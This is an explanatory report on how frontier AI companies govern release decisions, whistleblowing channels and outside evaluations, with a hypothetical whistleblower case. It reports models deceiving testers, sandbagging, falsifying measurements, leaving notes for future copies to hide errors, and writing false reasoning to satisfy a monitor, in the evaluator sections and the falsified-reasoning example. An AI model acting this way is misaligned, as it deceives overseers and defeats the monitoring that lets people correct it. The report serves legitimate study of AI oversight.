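OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a looser process. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 rules the group reviewed every release in scope. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The new wording may only be shorthand, but taken literally, it lets the leadership choose when to ask the group for advice.

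### Anthropic: an officer, a board and a trust

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who made sure the company followed the policy. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust beforehand, which gave both bodies time to object but no power to veto the decision.

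The trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic set it up to eventually elect a majority of the company's board, which gives it indirect power over who runs the company.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead of setting fixed stopping points, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it estimates the risks of all its deployed models and explains why it is going ahead.

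The rewritten policy contains one real veto. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what its rivals already cause. Anthropic therefore needs outside consent to proceed on the grounds that somebody else would release a dangerous model anyway.

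Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy three more times, most recently with version 3.3 in May. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it may still pause development whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige anyone to do so. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trust.

As at OpenAI, whether evidence of deception matters depends mostly on a model's abilities. Anthropic's older rules required it to set out the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals, and its defences against them, once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage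 by the model anyway. This was sensible, since a model that deceives its testers can make itself look less capable than it is.

In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These failures were small, and the company judged that they posed minimal risk, but outsiders would have had little chance of noticing them without the disclosure.

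### Google DeepMind: levels without named deciders

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, is the fourth version published since May 2024. Staff run "early warning" tests to see how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability. When the model reaches an alert threshold, they assess the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually means tighter security or limits on use. For the most dangerous levels, they must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

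The rules set out when Google may accept a risk, but not who accepts it. The conditions typically begin "we assess", and the closest the rules come to naming a decision-maker is an "appropriate governance function", which may approve a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Version 2.0 named internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, to approve response plans. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary that is otherwise fairly positive about the update, calls the section "thin" and finds little outside accountability.

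Google comes closest of the three to a threshold for deception. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to hide what it does and understand its situation. If a model reaches this level, Google must judge that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. An employee's record of real deception by the model would bear directly on the second judgment.

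The judgment is due only before an outside release or high-risk internal use. Google can keep developing the model without it, and researchers are likely to first see deception during training.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Reviewers of Risk Reports, including outsiders whom the trust approves | Internal and outside experts, as needed |
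| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2 rule) | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board, including its Safety and Security Committee | Board and trust hold a veto when the decision relies on marginal risk | Nobody named in the rules on accepting risk |
| Does deception alone trigger a review? | Not of a release, though it may open an incident investigation | No fixed trigger; misalignment risk belongs in the company's risk reporting | No, but a high ability to act by stealth does |
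| Must the board be told? | Its committee gets briefings on major releases, with no stated duty to report each finding | The trust gets regular briefings; both must approve marginal-risk decisions | No such duty in the rules on accepting risk |

The companies also differ on what they may do when a rival is careless. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms what the rival has done, admits the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google may weigh what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Only Anthropic's rule requires someone other than the executives to agree. Pressure from rivals is the most likely reason to release a model despite a warning, so a veto probably matters most in these cases.

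### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

The only public clash between a board and a chief executive at a leading AI company was at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and had hindered its work. Four of the six directors backed the decision: three outsiders and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

Much of the evidence came from senior staff. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go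 away. An ordinary researcher could hardly have expected an easier way to raise such concerns.

Some of the dispute was about safety reviews. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal gave an example in 2025. Altman had told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

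OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has, firing the chief executive, but could not keep him out. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The four had told staff and investors very little about their reasons, which made it harder for anyone to support them.

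The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published a summary but kept the full report private, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the episode that Hagey describes.

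### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. In May 2024 both men left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining work into other groups.

Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never given it the promised share.

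In this case the team escalated a series of requests and a standing disagreement about priorities, and the company's leaders decided against it. The amount of computing power the team received is not public. OpenAI's promise also did not specify how to count the 20% or how quickly to provide it, so the company could fall behind without any single decision to break the promise.

The Superalignment team had no power over releases, and without computing power it could not produce the evidence that might have changed someone's mind. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership still decides how many resources safety work gets. Withholding resources from monitoring is harder, because OpenAI's newer rules bar its most capable models from certain work without a monitor. Constantin estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. But monitoring catches known kinds of misbehaviour,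 and the Superalignment team was meant to study problems that nobody yet knew how to detect.

### Pauses at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI also voluntarily paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one that works through lengthy tasks with little supervision, after incidents while the model was doing real work. The framework is weakest on internal use, because most of its steps lead up to an outside release.

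The August pauses were larger. OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold and stopped some work on it. It then halted training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, Free Press Journal reports. Many Astra and cyber projects had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Glaese said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

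The framework left these decisions to the chief executive or a designee, and Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the August measures to the press. Such statements don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for the pauses or learned of them afterwards, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose this. OpenAI must publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, but not when it pauses. It must also keep an internal record of the group's advice, and employees can request a summary.

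These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept a delay. They are weaker evidence about the procedure, because the main trigger in August was a hacking ability, which the framework covers in detail, and because the company was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which it calls a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool helps once someone has decided to stop a model, but it doesn't determine who makes that decision.

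### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a finding about a model's behaviour stopping a release came in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Deception was among the reported reasons. OpenAI has since mentioned holding the model back in its account of how it manages risk.

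The evidence came from OpenAI's internal alignment tests, so at least part of the escalation route worked. Staff looked for this kind of behaviour, found it, and reported it to someone who could cancel a launch. The company also bore a commercial cost, which it limited by releasing other models. It published safety documentation for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and by November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

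It is harder to tell which rule, if any, stopped the release. Deception alone does not block a release under the 2025 framework. OpenAI may have applied the requirement that safeguards for a highly capable model must withstand any deception testers find, since the earlier Astra was already at Critical. Or the leadership may have judged the model unfit to sell, which needs no framework. A rule would bind OpenAI again if the next model raised the same problem, but the leadership could judge differently under more commercial pressure.

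Under the general process, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees it. This doesn't show what the advisory group recommended, how often the model deceived its testers, or whether any director pressed for the delay. The case also doesn't test the board's power, because the company's leadership held the model back itself and the committee had nothing to overrule. Such a test would require executives who want to release a model and directors who have seen the evidence against it.

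### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026, the day after the Journal's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments include internal controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) and other coverage. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

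The accord's request for a board committee changes little at OpenAI, which has had one since 2024. Anthropic already has a trust with a right to briefings. The accord could matter more at a company whose framework gives directors no stated part in accepting a risk. Even there, a committee's value depends on details such as whether staff can reach it without going through the chief executive, whether it must be told about deception that crosses no threshold, and whether a release waits for its answer.

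Critics doubt that companies will settle such details against their own interests. Writing with a former AI company insider and another whistleblower advocate, Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under a voluntary regime a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. All three writers campaign on behalf of whistleblowers, and they wrote after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, so their distrust is unsurprising. Their argument still applies to the board committee, because the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise to have one or never tells it anything.

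## Written whistleblowing policies and anonymous channels inside companies

An employee whose manager has shelved a concern may be able to report it through a channel that bypasses the manager and sometimes reaches the board. The channel usually consists of a web form or telephone line that accepts anonymous reports, and a written policy on who reads them and what happens next. OpenAI opened a 24-hour Integrity Line for anonymous reports in April 2024, according to its announcement of its *Raising Concerns Policy*.

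These channels take weeks, so they suit disagreements that the ordinary route has failed to settle. They are too slow to stop a test run that is already going wrong.

### How a report moves through the channel

The AI Whistleblower Initiative considers OpenAI's rules the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can at any time go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The options in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) included a manager, HR, the legal department and the Integrity Line.

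Compliance can use the line to ask reporters follow-up questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. This protects against technical tracing, but the company may still be able to guess who made a report, since only a few people may have seen a particular model misbehave in a particular test. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, companies can probably work out who wrote many internal reports, and California law does not explicitly bar them from trying.

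The next step depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or a breach of company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The person who filed the report should get an update within 30 days.

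OpenAI treats a report that a model behaves unsafely as an "AI Safety Concern", which gets a lighter review that the company specifies is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

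The lighter process is reasonable because experts often disagree in good faith about what a transcript shows, and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule them. But it examines the decision more than the model, so someone who believes that executives understood a danger and went ahead anyway may be told that the decision was made by the right executives.

Intent can determine which of the two processes handles a report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who reports that a model lied should therefore expect a review, but one who reports that a manager deliberately kept the lie from the Safety Advisory Group has grounds to expect an investigation.

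### The channel that SB 53 requires

OpenAI sends safety concerns to the board's committee only "as appropriate". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers (companies with the most computing-intensive models and over $500 million in annual revenue) to run an anonymous internal channel and escalate concerns on a fixed schedule.

The channel must be open to covered employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules in the same law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response.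 At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly rule is probably the most useful part, because it stops management from deciding whether the board hears of a concern. But the exception for accused officers is narrow. Someone who reports a deceptive model usually accuses nobody, so the report goes to every officer, including any who overrode the warning. The exception also does not prevent an accused executive from running the inquiry.

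The law requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could assign the channel to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also finds it unclear which employees are covered. A broad reading would include anyone in information security, while a narrow one would include only staff who work on catastrophic risks.

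Companies may also disagree about whether they have to provide the channel. In January 2026 the institute counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, based on public evidence. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, describes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to Californian and European rules, though the channel requirement may not apply to all of them.

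### Why good faith may not be enough

SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. To send a report, a covered employee must believe it in good faith, which is mainly a matter of honesty. To be protected under the same section, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses the danger or the violation, which also depends on whether the facts support the belief.

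According to the Institute for Law & AI, this means that someone who files an honest report on thin evidence has used the channel properly but has no claim under the section if the company discovers who they are and dismisses them.

The institute generally regards reasonable cause as a standard that favours whistleblowers, since it doesn't require them to be right. But an employee who reports model deception must have reasonable cause to believe that the lying creates a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Ten transcripts might be ample reason to think that a model lied without being good reason to think that the lying is that dangerous.

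There are reasons to set a lower bar for reporting than for lawsuits. A low bar for reporting lets a company hear about weak signals early, and a higher bar for lawsuits discourages people from filing a report only to make themselves harder to fire. But an employee whose evidence falls between the two bars carries the risk, and early evidence of deception tends to fall there.

OpenAI's own promise is wider, protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", with no minimum number of deaths. It is doubtful that an employee could enforce that promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management"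 from its definition of retaliation, which leaves room for dispute over whether a bad review after a report is retaliation.

### What the companies have published

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy of their own by January 2026, and Anthropic's was partial. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the published policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's unpublished policies cover other concerns.

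| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners such as evaluators |
| Which concerns count | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Does model behaviour count? | Yes; the examples include unsafe behaviour and misleading outputs | Where it points to a breach of that policy |
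| Who receives reports | Compliance, or for misconduct also a manager, HR, Legal and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
| Are outside reports allowed? | Yes, to public authorities and without notice to OpenAI | Yes, by Anthropic's account of its wider policy |

OpenAI's list of outside authorities includes Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general, but not journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as a kind of misconduct. In an appendix for staff in the European Union, it acknowledges that the law may protect going public in limited circumstances, for example when the danger is imminent. Only that appendix contains a promise not to reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, except where the law requires it.

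Anthropic also has channels for concerns that don't involve a policy breach. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Only a third channel, for breaches of the scaling policy, is described there as anonymous. Someone who sees a Claude model deceive its testers in a way that doesn't breach that policy may therefore have to report it under their own name.

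The officer who receives Anthropic's anonymous reports shared the final say on safeguards under the older scaling policy, so a report that a release broke the rules could be a complaint about the officer. The rule that sends such complaints to the president helps only if someone recognises that the report is one.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) came out. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Google's general code of conduct gives staff and contractors reporting channels and forbids retaliation against them. The code protects people who report fraud more clearly than people who report that a model hides its actions.

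Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable when AIWI checked in January 2026, though they may well have private policies. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed five developers for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least two said they had an unpublished policy, and one declined to answer.

### The campaign to publish the policies

Much of this is public because AIWI has pressed for it. It launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German charity that hosts it. OpenAI was then the only leading developer that had published a policy, which it did after a scandal over its exit agreements. More than 35 people and organisations signed up, including former AI company employees. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first, then figures on how the channels perform, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous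 and the rate of retaliation.

Anthropic followed by publishing its own policy in December 2025. AIWI praised it as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, although the law does not require companies to publish their internal policies. Anthropic also committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy, but AIWI had no details of what these would measure.

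AIWI may have had more influence over the content of OpenAI's policy. It sent OpenAI a critique of the three-page 2024 version and found that the 13-page replacement at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. However, OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the critique arrived. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. The policy also contains no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports in SB 53, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

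AIWI gives OpenAI too much credit for ending its silence towards people who report concerns. The two-day and 30-day deadlines it cites are in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct, and OpenAI does not promise either deadline to a researcher who reports a deceptive model.

AIWI, which Koch founded, is an advocacy group. Anyone can check its reading of a published policy against the text, but its claims about staff are harder to assess. On its campaign page, AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they don't say how many people answered.

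AIWI also warns that internal reporting is dangerous, because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had reported internally first. AIWI's figures also show that 75% of the successful cases at the commission in 2021 involved people who had done the same. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would have done so even if it carried no extra risk. The difference between the two figures may reflect a real danger, but they describe different groups of people. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious is sound whether or not internal reporting adds risk.

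### An example: a model that falsifies its reasoning

Suppose a researcher works at a large frontier developer in California that has adopted OpenAI's policy. In January she compares an agent's chain of thought with its activity logs. In 30 of 400 runs, the agent wrote that it had completed a safety check that the logs show it skipped. A monitor was reading its reasoning in nearly all of those 30 runs, and she suspects that the model writes false reasoning to satisfy the monitor. Her team lead blames a logging fault and wants to keep the 15 March release date.

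Raising the matter with her lead was part of her job, which can weaken her legal protection. AIWI warns that states do not consistently protect "duty speech", the reports that safety staff make as routine work. SB 53 should help her because it specifically covers people responsible for safety.

On 2 February she files an anonymous report. If she describes a danger to the public, she has to connect 30 false statements to a catastrophe. She could instead argue that the company has broken the law. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If she has reasonable cause to believe that it failed to report one, California's general whistleblower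 law also protects her. The increased risk is doubtful, and would be easier to show for a model that can carry out cyberattacks than for one that formats spreadsheets.

She also has to decide how much detail to give. The run numbers would let the reviewers confirm her finding within a day, but only three people have opened those logs, so including the numbers could identify her. She gives a date range instead, and the review takes longer. She keeps her copies on the company's systems, because the policy treats taking documents elsewhere as misconduct unless the law protects it.

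Compliance asks two experts to review the 30 cases. If they helped train the model, they are judging their own work, but the policy mentions a check for conflicts of interest only in its misconduct procedure. Suppose they confirm 27 of the cases. Compliance can send the finding to the Safety Advisory Group before the release, or decide that the right people already know and close the review. Either way, under SB 53 the researcher should hear by early March how the inquiry stands and what the company has done.

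If Compliance closes the review and the company sends its quarterly report on 31 March, the directors will first learn of the deception 16 days after the release. If she had filed in early April, they might not have heard until the end of June. The directors receive her report and the company's response. The executive who approved the release receives them too, because she accused nobody. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could then demand new safeguards or order a halt. SB 53 does not require directors to reply, and she will learn what they thought only if it leads to an action that the company includes in her next monthly update.

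## Outside evaluators as a route, and the dismissals at OpenAI

With the company's permission, an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research can test whether an unreleased model deceives people, which a journalist or a lawmaker cannot do. The company usually decides which models, records and staff the evaluator sees. The evaluator can advise against a release but cannot block it.

An employee who sends a transcript to an outside evaluator without permission may be breaking confidentiality rules, even if the evaluator has a contract with the company, so this route doesn't work like a hotline. Staff whose job includes talking to evaluators have more freedom. The extent of that freedom became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

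### How evidence goes out and comes back

Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a release. The company gives the evaluator access to a version of the model, the evaluator runs its own tests and reports back, and the company summarises the results in the model's system card. OpenAI has given evaluators early access since GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and attempts to subvert oversight. Some reviewers have had less than a week before release and others more than 20 working days, which is long enough to adapt a test and run it again.

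The evaluator sometimes also publishes its own account. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 submitting falsified measurements to auditors, breaking explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately doing badly on tests to keep its abilities. GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it did so. A separate account lets readers check whether a company's summary is fair.

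METR used a different sequence for its study of four companies' internal models. It first wrote a private report for each company, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

Companies have good reasons to want this kind of control. A detailed account of a model's training can help competitors, and a description of a weakness in a monitor can help an attacker. But the company that decides what is confidential also has an interest in hiding embarrassing evidence. Even if it leaves an evaluator's conclusion unchanged, it may remove the transcripts that would persuade a sceptical reader.

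### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at very high rates. In some tests it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

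Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the system card. It attributed the behaviour mainly to a flaw that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation. It also noted that Apollo's scenarios were extreme and said further training had largely fixed the flaw.

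In this case an evaluator gave unwelcome advice, Anthropic changed the model, and the public could read about both. The effect of the advice is less clear. Anthropic said it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have retrained the model anyway. It also decided for itself that the repair was good enough, and the public learned of the advice because the company chose to publish it.

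### The September pledges

Testing one version of a model reveals little about what happened earlier in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose long before any release. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on whether its monitors cover everything and how it responds to alarms. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this access, but the OpenAI model that drove the attack was never meant for release, so a test tied to a release would probably have missed it.

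On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced models, and Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators as a first step. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Koch and his co-authors recall that he called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a security hole, but when the finding is that a model already in use deceives people, users learn about the deception later.

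Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work differs a good deal:

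| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and in a later exercise the company's monitors | OpenAI "intends" to run both; the first is limited to one training run |
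| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to find out whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

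Apollo will get relevant code and data, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold or redact it merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may also explain publicly how any redaction affects its conclusions. Outsiders still couldn't check whether a redaction was necessary, though Apollo could at least complain about it.

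Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public description of such terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Its staff can read raw chains of thought and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal models, so the public report will cover only released ones.

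The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This may be the most important term in any of the agreements, because it should give the directors an outsider's assessment of whether the company's deception tests work, in addition to the executives' account. The committee still has to decide whether to act on that assessment.

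### Can an employee talk to an embedded evaluator?

An OpenAI employee who has seen a model lie can't contact Apollo's team in confidence. Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has authorised, and it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the authorised list.

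Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps an engineer's misunderstanding from being published as a finding. It also means an authorised employee helps most by telling Apollo where to look, for example by naming a training run in which a model hid its errors. Apollo could then confirm the behaviour from the records, if the run is within its scope.

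Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. An assessor with access to Slack might have found out whom the late-May team told about the agents' message board.

Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor, and notes that OpenAI admits METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI in a separate matter. Mowshowitz is more positive about the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to bring them in, but he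 agrees that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on about 1 October 2026, two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord promising outside evaluation. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni says he was also involved in investigating the attack. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals.

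The three describe different conversations with the company.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he writes that the company told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

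Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on a commitment across several companies to keep models' reasoning readable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his belief that the company fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

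Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her over her access to an executive's email inbox. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own in her phone's mail app. She wrote that "none of this was hidden" and that, after opening a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

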